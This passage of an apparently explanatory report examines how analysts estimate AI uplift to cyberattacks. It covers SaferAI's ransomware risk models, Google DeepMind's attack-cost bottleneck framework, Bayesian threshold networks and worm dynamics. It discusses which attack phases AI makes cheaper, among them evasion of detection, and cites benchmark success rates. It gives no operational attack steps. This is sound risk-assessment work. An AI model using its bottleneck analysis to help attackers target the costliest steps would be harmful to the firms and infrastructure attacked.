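This corresponds to 128 successful attacks. As a check, the researchers scaled up the implied ransom income to cover everyone they think works as an affiliate. They got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million in ransoms that one blockchain analysis firm counted worldwide in 2024. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss.

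Each baseline model had one specialist reviewer. To see whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer a model in which they had falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch conspicuous errors, but the test was very small, with one reviewer and three false numbers, and it doesn't show that he could have produced accurate figures himself.

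### From benchmark scores to risk factors

The risk models need a measure of how capable the attackers' AI is. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks mentioned earlier, has a built-in difficulty scale based on how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that researchers reported for a reward. It has no such scale, so a language model ranked the tasks by difficulty in several ways, and a human expert checked part of the combined ranking.

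They then assigned a benchmark to each factor. They used BountyBench for getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, and the number of groups and attempts. They used Cybench for movement through the network, encryption and damage. Some of these matches are poor. For example, they tied ransom size to Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, while acknowledging that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

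For each factor, Murray and colleagues asked experts a question of this form: if this task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve, what is the chance that the group gets in? They defined "reliably" as more than nine times out of ten, and asked the experts to consider what else an AI that strong could do. The answers form a curve relating benchmark level to the risk factor. When a new model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark level to estimate its risk from the existing curve, without consulting the experts again.

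This requires reducing a model's score to a single "hardest task", but models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3, the best performer available to them on BountyBench, had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so Murray and colleagues treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those, plus three much harder ones. They describe the procedure as imperfect, and add that missing results for newer models probably made the AI of the time look weaker than it was. Much stronger models have appeared since.

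Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the estimates agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first answered alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, before giving final estimates alone. Each round required 50 such answers, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty each. According to SaferAI, one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks, so the panel covered only the ransomware attack on smaller firms.

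The experts' discussion shows which assumptions their estimates depend on. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the main barrier to becoming an affiliate of a ransomware operator is not technical. For example, LockBit, once the leading operator, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without an operator. The experts agreed that AI could speed up the slowest technical work, but disagreed about whether groups would use the saved time to attack more often, since more attacks attract more attention. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at programming would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

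The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty for one factor. These results don't show whether the group was right, because all nine experts could be wrong in the same direction.

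### Combining the estimates

A Bayesian network stores the estimates. This is a diagram in which each quantity is a node, and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Here the benchmark level (B) sits at the top, with arrows to the number of groups, the attempts, the damage and each attack step. Setting B to a given level changes all the others. For the chance of success the network multiplies

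P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

where the vertical bar means "given".

Strictly, the probability of each step should be conditional on all the earlier steps, so the third term should be P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2, B). Murray and colleagues justify conditioning on only the previous step by noting that the attack fails if any step fails, but that isn't enough on its own. Suppose half of all firms are careless, and that steps 1 and 3 always work against careless firms and never against careful ones, while step 2 works half the time against both. The true chance that all three succeed is 25%. If an attacker can succeed at step 2 without step 1, success at step 2 carries no information about whether the firm is careless. P(step 3 | step 2) is then 50%, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If step 2 is possible only after step 1, success at step 2 means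 that the firm is careless, so step 3 is certain and the formula gives the correct 25%.

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the previous one, gives the exact probability that an attack succeeds when each step can succeed only if all the earlier ones have. Most of an intrusion works like this, since attackers can't spread through a network they haven't entered. The experts estimating these probabilities must also read "the previous step succeeded" as "everything so far has succeeded". If they instead picture an average firm at each step, the model will probably underestimate the chance of success, because firms with weak defences against one step tend to have weak defences against others.

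Next, each expert's best guess and range have to become a probability distribution. For a chance of success, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of groups they use the PERT distribution, which is a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with m as the most likely value. Its mean is

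(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

For a minimum of 1 group, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean is 13.5, which is higher than the most likely value because of the long upper tail. The $102 million figure comes from multiplying most likely values, so it is only a rough guide to the mean of the full model.

Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the resulting loss. The published table of values with AI is based on 100,000 runs. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. For example, if one expert expects 10 groups to make 100 attempted attacks each, and another expects 100 groups to make 1,000 each, their answers imply totals of 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, an average of 50,500. Mixing their answers would add two combinations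 of 10,000 attempts, a total neither expert expects, and lower the average to 30,250.

The result is a spread of possible values for the average yearly loss, which reflects the experts' uncertainty and not how much losses would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare catastrophes, which people find hard to include when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling these separately in future.

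### The same attack with AI

Murray and colleagues had nine scenarios to estimate but a human panel for only one, so they used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist, and had it work through each question in stages. A second round did not improve the answers much, so they used only one round. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

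The table compares the baseline for the ransomware attack with the simulated experts' most likely values. "Saturated" means an AI that can solve essentially everything in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
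| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The four remaining steps stay at their baseline values, because Murray and colleagues did not ask about any step that already worked at least 85% of the time. The chance of success rises from 6.4% to 10.4% with the AI of October 2025, and to 13.2% at saturation. If each group still makes 200 attempts, expected annual harm rises from about $104 million to $229 million and then $445 million. These figures are products of most likely values, so they won't match the simulated means. Because the changes multiply, expected harm more than doubles between the first two columns even though no single row rises by more than about a quarter.

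The changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The estimated chance of getting in runs from 25% to 90% without AI, and from 18% to 93% with the AI of October 2025. The estimated number of groups runs from 1 to 40 without AI, and from 4 to 58 with it. The values in three rows also fall slightly from the October 2025 column to the saturated column, although a stronger AI should not make attackers worse at running code, reduce the number of victims who pay or lower the average ransom.

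Leaving out the four easy steps saved the experts time, but it could miss a substantial part of AI's effect. Although a step that works 90% of the time has little room to improve on its own, if AI made all four flawless, the chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.7. That is about the same as the modelled effect of October 2025 AI on all the other steps combined.

### Which factor accounts for the increase

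Murray and colleagues divide the increase in expected harm among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.1. Together, these changes multiply expected harm by 3.96. The dollar amount each factor adds depends on the order in which the changes are applied. With a baseline of $100 million, doubling the chance of success adds $100 million if it comes first and $198 million if it comes last. The Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

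Logarithms make this simple because they turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order. That amount is the logarithm of its multiplier:

| Factor | Multiplier | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1.5 | 0.405 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 | 0.182 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 7% |
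| Total | 3.96 | 1.376 | 100%, allowing for rounding |

A factor that falls gets a negative share, and the shares are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 100%. They therefore show how much each factor contributed to a change relative to the others, but not how large the overall change was. If AI doubled the chance of success and halved the number of actors, the shares would be +50% and −50%, even though expected harm would be unchanged.

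No factor dominates across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounts for most of the increase in one scenario may hardly matter in another, or may fall. The only consistent result is that the number of attempts per actor is never the largest driver. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks raise the risk of detection and need more infrastructure.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends most on five tactics: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. In the ransomware model, the experts estimated only these five, so the finding partly reflects which questions they were asked.

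SaferAI also uses logarithms to find the steps at which attackers most often fail:

share of a step = log(1 ÷ chance at that step) ÷ log(1 ÷ chance of the whole attack)

At the most likely baseline values for the ransomware attack, execution accounts for 25% of the difficulty, initial access for 19%, lateral movement for 16% and privilege escalation for 13%. SaferAI's analysis ranks privilege escalation above lateral movement at baseline, probably because it uses averages and the range for privilege escalation reaches down to 25%. The order of these two steps reverses with the AI of late 2025, and initial access becomes a less important obstacle at saturation. Results like this could help a defender decide where to spend money, but when two steps are this close, their order can depend on the choice of average.

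### Better attacks, more attacks, bigger targets

In the report, efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks a year. In the ransomware example, the most likely values give an efficacy uplift of 1.6 with the AI of October 2025. If attempts per group stay constant, volume uplift is 1.2.

With the AI of October 2025, efficacy rises in seven of the nine scenarios, all except OC5 espionage and data theft with bought passwords. Volume rises most for phishing and data theft. Phishing has the largest overall increase, which the simulated experts explained by saying that existing AI was already useful for gathering information about recipients and writing them personalised emails. For sabotage of a major utility, they thought the AI of 2025 would help little with sophisticated exploits, but expected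 much more help from an AI that could solve both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helps either weak or strong attackers more.

They have no formula for target uplift, so they compare paired scenarios. In the ransomware pair, AI raises the number of groups that attack smaller firms but hardly changes the number that attack large ones, so there is no clear sign of target uplift. For power utilities the evidence is mixed. More attackers turn to the major utility, especially at saturation, but successful attacks increase more against the regional one. Ratios also don't work for attacks that don't happen today, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

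The two apparent falls in expected harm, for OC5 espionage and for ransomware against large firms, may not be real. One explanation for them is that AI hinders attackers. The simulated experts wrote that the tools of 2025 could mislead a skilled group or slow it down. However, they also expected OC5 attackers to be good enough to limit such problems, and a very capable group would presumably stop using a tool that made its attacks worse.

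The other explanation is that the simulated experts tended to replace baseline ranges, which often have long upper tails, with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the earlier example of 1 to 40 groups with 10 most likely, the mean was 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 to reflect a slight increase from AI, but gives a range of 6 to 16, the mean falls to 11, a drop of 19%. Small drops in several factors compound when the factors are multiplied, and at OC5 all four factors fell.

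Murray and colleagues think both explanations apply. The statistical one could also affect the seven scenarios where harm rises, making the uplift look smaller than the experts' best guesses imply.

### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware attack on smaller firms is the only scenario that both humans and simulated experts estimated. Their probability estimates agree well. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

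That second gap has a large effect on the total. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference. The human panel estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, even though it assumed a weaker AI for the factors tied to Cybench. For those factors, the human estimates for October 2025 assumed a model that could manage an 11-minute task, while the simulated experts assumed one that could manage a 43-minute task.

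The human estimates are not better in every respect. Their distribution is so lopsided that the mean is higher than at least three quarters of the values, so a minority of very high estimates produces much of the average. The human estimates do spread out more as the AI gets stronger, which makes sense because nobody has yet seen those abilities in use. The simulated experts' estimates show no such pattern, and are sometimes lower for a more capable AI. Five roles played by the same model are probably less independent than five people, so their closer agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

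The other eight scenarios have no human panel to compare with. If the pattern holds, the published increases are too low. But that extrapolates from one ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' errors may be different for espionage or sabotage.

### How far the numbers can be used

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and they call the results illustrative, not a forecast. They think the models can already help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. These comparisons also need care, because the falls for espionage and large-firm ransomware show that the method can get even the direction of a change wrong.

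The nine risk models do not add up to total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues kept narrowing the scenarios so they could estimate the factors, and the ransomware model covers about 10 groups out of an assumed 700 affiliates. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know its effect on all cybercrime, which would take many more scenarios. The risk models also hold defences constant and leave out a factor for safeguards.

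The best argument for this approach is that people can check its predictions against recorded losses. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses then stay flat, analysts know something is wrong and can look for the faulty factor, which is much harder with a prediction of "significant" uplift. The current models are difficult to test this way because they assume every attacker makes full use of AI. If ransomware losses did not double, the estimates might be too high, or criminals might have been slow to adopt the tools. SaferAI describes comparing its models with real incidents as essential but has not yet done so.

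People disagree about whether splitting risk into so many factors helps. But the split lets readers challenge individual estimates, which a single overall figure would not. Anyone who thinks that 200 attempts per group should be 400 can change that number and see the total double. Someone who thinks that ransomware groups are short of trustworthy partners rather than technical skill can dispute the number of groups and leave the other estimates alone.

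In 2026 SaferAI was working to add other indicators, including cyber ranges and incident trackers, because two benchmarks provide little evidence about many of the steps. It has also begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework of actors, attempts, success and damage transfers fairly easily. However, Murray and colleagues could start from thousands of known attacks for ransomware, while for biological weapons nearly every factor in the baseline itself would have to come from expert judgement.

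## The case for measuring attack costs and updating on new evidence

SaferAI's models need an estimate for every factor that links benchmark scores to financial damage, and many of those estimates are guesses. A team at Google DeepMind has proposed a narrower approach, which measures how much cheaper AI makes the expensive parts of an attack. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to calculate the probability that a risk has passed an agreed limit, and to update that probability whenever new evidence arrives.

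### Why the expensive steps matter most

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for the demanding stages of an attack. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. These demands have mostly limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

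Savings at different steps can have very different effects, as in this invented attack:

| Invented case | Building the exploit | Researching the target | Delivery | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $43,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| AI makes delivery free | $43,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $48,000 |
| AI makes the exploit cheap | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

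An OC2 operation, with a budget of up to $10,000, can afford only the $9,000 version of the attack. The saving also matters to groups that could already afford the $48,000 version. If the attack has a 10% chance of bringing in $200,000, it brings in $20,000 on average, so it loses money at a cost of $48,000 and makes money at $9,000. In this example, AI hasn't raised the chance of success or the damage per attack, so any extra harm comes from new attackers and additional attempts.

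In its analysis, SaferAI looks for the steps where attackers often fail, which can differ from the steps that cost the most. Building an exploit may be slow and expensive but fairly reliable for a team with enough time, whereas a phishing email costs almost nothing and usually fails. Making the exploit cheaper mainly changes who can attack, while attackers with a more convincing email mainly succeed more often.

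### How Google DeepMind found the costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded across more than 20 countries. Many were mundane, such as reading up on known software flaws, polishing fraudulent emails or getting help with scripts. The researchers combined these records with a public list of major incidents and with breach data from Mandiant, Google's security business. They favoured attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven:

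- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- flooding a service with traffic
- intercepting communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit
- zero-day attacks

They compare this list to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Google would estimate the cost of the same attacks again as models improve, and change the basket as attackers change their habits. Starting from recorded misuse keeps the basket close to what attackers do, but it also introduces a delay, because people use a model for what it already does well. Records from weak models are therefore a poor guide to attacks that only a stronger model would make worthwhile. The records also count attempts to use AI, whether or not the AI helped.

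To estimate costs, ten offensive security experts at Google considered 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two cases and estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the labour at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

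| Phase | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the exploit or malware) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
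| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

On these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would make an attack about 18% cheaper, while one that made installation free would save only 3%. But costs vary widely between cases. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation, the average cost of the "actions on objectives" phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

The survey is less informative about ordinary crime, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact and priced each as a single operation. A gang that spends $43,000 on an exploit and uses it against 100 firms pays $430 per victim, so the exploit may no longer be its bottleneck. Pricing labour at Google salaries also makes it look expensive relative to servers and equipment, which would overstate the share of costs that labour-intensive phases account for when criminals earn less.

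### What the tests found

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks from the testing company Pattern Labs, which they matched to the bottlenecks. The model, limited to 30 commands per task, solved 11 tasks: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in command syntax or kept trying minor variations of a generic approach that had already failed.

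The success rate was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The last two figures probably represent one success each, out of 9 and 16 tasks, so a second success would have doubled either rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly offered attackers speed and scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough abilities. That finding no longer describes leading models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's Astra was finding unknown flaws in hardened software and building working attacks on them.

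The 2025 results also raise a problem for using cost as the only measure. Gemini did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues say matters mostly during installation and command and control. Those two phases take the smallest share of resources in their survey, yet the researchers describe evasion as an area where AI has significant potential. They may well be right, because a step that takes few resources can still decide whether defenders stop the attack. A cost estimate alone doesn't capture that effect on the chance of success.

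The framework is supposed to produce a "cost differential score" for each model. Rodriguez and colleagues did not give a numerical score for Gemini. They published success rates and a heat map of possible savings for different phases and types of attack. Turning a success rate into a saving takes further assumptions. Suppose an attacker tries a model first and hires an expert only if it fails:

average saving = chance the model succeeds × expert's fee − cost of using the model and checking its work

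If the model has a 30% chance of success, the fee is $10,000 and the costs are $500, the attacker saves $2,500 on average. This assumes that the model does as well on the real task as on the test, and that the attacker can tell when it has failed, which a novice may not be able to do.

Rodriguez and colleagues said they would keep updating the attack types, the bottlenecks and the tests. Google does not appear to have published a cost differential score for any later model. The cyber threshold in its September 2025 safety framework, released six months after the paper, doesn't mention attack costs. But Jackson and colleagues report that one of the AI company Magic's triggers is a fall of at least tenfold in what it costs an expert attacker to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

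### Thresholds as probabilities

Magic's figure is unusual. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, object that most developers' cyber thresholds are strict yes-or-no lines, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as risky, even if the tests can't reliably tell them apart.

They also think the thresholds focus too much on spectacular feats and can miss small improvements to common attacks. They criticize vague wording, unclear baselines, and thresholds that don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. OpenAI once had a more precise test, which counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues say the reason is unknown.

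They instead propose breaking a threshold into measurable variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses to store its estimates. Test results would inform the nodes for what a model can do, while incident data and threat reports would inform those for what attackers and defenders are doing. Experts would fill the gaps. Analysts would use the network to calculate the probability that the risk had crossed the threshold, and update that probability as evidence arrived.

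To combine opinion with data, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of observations. Suppose experts think that 10% of employees would open a certain kind of AI-written email, and analysts give this estimate the weight of 50 observations, or 5 openings out of 50. In a trial, 60 of 200 employees then open the email. The updated estimate is

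(5 + 60) ÷ (50 + 200) = 26%

If the analysts had given the experts' judgment as much weight as 1,000 observations, the same trial would have moved the estimate only to 13%. The choice of weight can therefore affect the answer as much as the evidence does. Jackson and colleagues would base the weight on how confident the experts are, which is a problem if some experts misjudge their own uncertainty, as some on SaferAI's panel did.

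### The phishing network

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show what such a network might look like. Their example threshold is roughly the point at which AI changes attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They treat deception of people as one part of that threshold, and phishing as one part of deception.

They draw on the research literature to identify three ways in which AI helps a phisher. It can write realistic messages and copy websites, choose targets and personalise the approach, and automate the campaign. They add a fourth variable for the volume of attacks, with four possible states, and set countermeasures against all of these. They also list evidence that could inform each variable. For example, black-market prices could show how easily criminals can obtain automated tools, and tests of email filters could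 show how well defences work. In their example diagram, nodes such as an AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering lead to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A version with invented numbers shows what the network could do:

| Invented case | Chance that the email is expert-quality | Emails the filter stops | Chance that an employee receives and opens it |
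|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 80% | 2.5% |
| New model | 90% | 80% | 3.7% |
| New model, better filter | 90% | 90% | 1.85% |

The table assumes that employees open 20% of the expert-quality emails that reach them and 5% of the others. If the agreed limit were 3%, the new model would exceed it until the filter improved. Accounting for such changes in defences is an advantage over SaferAI's current models, which hold defences constant. But opening an email is several steps away from a financial loss, so the network would need to extend much further to measure harm.

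Jackson and colleagues give plenty of statistics for the real phishing case but no risk estimate. They cite an industry group's count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI. They call their small networks "toy" models and acknowledge that no standard method exists for translating test results into probabilities. They leave it to society to decide how high a probability should count as intolerable.

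Filling in the nodes would be difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no public source has complete data on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms, even though criminals have long targeted the sector heavily. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, so analysts need several independent sources. Analysts must also keep revising the network's structure, since new kinds of attack may need new nodes.

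Jackson and colleagues point to fields with little accident data, such as shipping and chemical safety, where researchers have used Bayesian networks successfully. They prefer these networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations usually need historical data. This contrast seems overstated, because Murray and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network that they filled largely with expert estimates. Neither technique makes up for gaps in the experts' knowledge.

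A better argument for the Berkeley proposal is that researchers could test it against past attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network the data available before a known AI-assisted campaign and checking whether it would have predicted the campaign. They name two possible tests from 2025, a data-extortion spree against 17 organisations and a Chinese state-sponsored espionage operation. Two cases could expose a missing variable, but they wouldn't establish that the network's probabilities are accurate.

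### Accounting for how developers release a model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on SaferAI's approach to propose a common minimum threshold for all developers. Existing cyber thresholds are hard to compare, because Google DeepMind's refers to harm and OpenAI's to capability, while Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Their model adds a factor for how people can get access to the AI:

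added annual harm = exposure × (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface. It is lower if the developer restricts access to vetted users, and can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Almost every other input is their own illustrative guess. They find that restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, so it isn't directly comparable with an annual total.

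Even with the lowest baseline of $100 billion, the implied added harm from public access is about $13 billion, still well above the limit. So the conclusion about public access doesn't depend much on the baseline, although it could change if the guesses about AI's effect are far too high. Whether restricted access is safe enough is much less certain, because nobody has measured how well vetting and monitoring keep attackers out.

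The minimum threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Its lowest level applies when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this, but GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Higher levels cover finding vulnerabilities autonomously and attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

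Anterola and colleagues don't want one lucky run to trigger the threshold, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is a single success, so their rule is the same as requiring at least one success. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would trigger the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. Fixing the number of runs in advance, as they propose, makes tests comparable, but the result still depends on luck.

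Weak probability estimates are a problem across cyber risk. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), which covers cyber losses in general rather than AI misuse specifically, notes that researchers have widely modelled the cost of incidents, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

### Which decisions each design can inform

The Google DeepMind and Berkeley designs differ from a model of expected loss in what they produce and how analysts would keep them current:

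| | Expected-loss model | Attack-cost framework | Bayesian threshold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Average yearly loss in dollars | Savings for attackers in each phase; so far only success rates and a heat map | Probability that risk has crossed a limit; so far only an illustrative structure |
| Main data | Attackers, attempts, success rates, damage and benchmark scores | Attack records, expert cost estimates and tests of costly steps | Test results, incident data, weighted expert estimates and an agreed limit |
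| When a new model appears | Look up its benchmark level on the existing curve | Run the tests again and estimate the new costs | Enter the new evidence and recalculate |
| Most suitable decision | Which risks to address first, and eventually how much harm to allow | Where to strengthen defences and what to test next | When to add safeguards or restrict release |

SaferAI's method is the quickest to update, as long as models still score differently on its benchmarks. Leading models already solve about 93% of Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues exclude it from their own indicators. Cost estimates don't have the same ceiling. Even after every model can build a particular exploit, its price can still fall from $2,000 to $200, and more people may be able to afford the attack.

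However, a fall in the cost of an attack doesn't show how much harm will follow. If ransomware groups lack trustworthy partners or a safe way to launder money, cheaper exploits may lead to few additional attacks. Someone deciding whether to release a model would still need to estimate how attackers respond to lower costs. A security team has an easier decision, because it can compare how much different defences would raise an attacker's costs and doesn't need to forecast national losses.

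The cost framework could also help fill a gap in the expected-loss models. Human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and puzzle-solving benchmarks provide little evidence about those. Estimates of an attack's cost with and without AI, together with data on criminals' budgets and earnings, would help experts judge how many new groups might start attacking and how many more attacks existing groups might attempt.

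## The case for asking experts for the total risk

SaferAI, Google DeepMind and the Berkeley group all build their estimates out of parts. The alternative is to show cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will probably do in a year. Supporters expect the answer to be more accurate than a product of narrow estimates. Their main objection to SaferAI's models is that multiplying fixed factors ignores how attackers and defenders react to each other. An expert who estimates the total can at least try to account for those reactions.

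### What a fixed multiplication leaves out

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on a country's small firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. AI then doubles the success rate. A static model changes that one factor and holds the others constant, so expected annual harm rises from $50 million to $100 million. In practice, easier attacks attract more attackers, and heavier losses push firms to spend more on defence:

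| Invented case | Attacks | Chance of success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | $50 million |
| AI doubles the success rate and nobody reacts | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million |
| Only attackers react | 1,500 | 10% | $150 million |
| Only defenders react | 1,000 | 6% | $60 million |
| Both react | 1,500 | 6% | $90 million |

The static figure is close to the one in the last row only because the two reactions it omits nearly cancel out. It is far too low if defenders are slow and far too high if attackers are short of recruits.

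Attackers can also react abruptly to a change in their success rate. A group that spends $7,000 on each attempt and collects $100,000 from each success has no reason to start at a 5% success rate, because it would lose $2,000 per attempt on average. At 10%, it would make $3,000. If defenders then caught up and cut the rate to 6%, the group would lose money again and should give up, so the 1,500 attacks in the table might not last. Criminals who hit the weakest firms first will also find the next ones harder, so doubling the number of attempts may not double the number of successes.

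Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how large the defenders' reaction can be. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, review a dataset of 17 major worm attacks. Thirteen came before 2005, including five in 2003. Microsoft responded by introducing regular security updates in 2003, and in 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. At the 2003 rate, there would have been 95 major attacks between 2005 and 2023, but the dataset has only four. Halstead and Righetti distrust the dataset's damage figures, but they think the decline is real.

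They expect AI that finds and exploits software flaws to increase the risk from worms at first, within about two weeks to three months of its release, because users take time to install updates. After perhaps 6 to 12 months, software that developers have already checked with AI starts to replace older software, and the net effect becomes unclear. A static model can't represent these changes in risk over time.

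Supporters of direct estimates argue that leaving out one factor that could greatly change the total causes a larger error than estimating several ordinary factors badly. They list many such factors. For example, governments might intervene if losses were visibly heading towards a disaster, AI might make new kinds of attack possible, and defenders might find more flaws in their own software than they could fix in time.

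### Why SaferAI still prefers narrow questions

SaferAI accepts much of this. It thinks the biggest drawback of its models for now is probably that they are static. It could link factors with copulas, functions that describe how quantities vary together, so that a rise in profits also raised the number of attacks. But each link would need another estimate, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. SaferAI also doubts that experts who give a total handle these reactions any better, since they have to work through all of them in their heads.

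SaferAI favors breaking the question into parts, partly because experts at its workshops said that narrower questions were easier to reason about. It also points to an elicitation textbook that cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, in which this approach gave better estimates. SaferAI concedes that these studies are old and may not apply to its type of model. It is also unsure whether the improvement remains once the answers to narrow questions are combined into a total.

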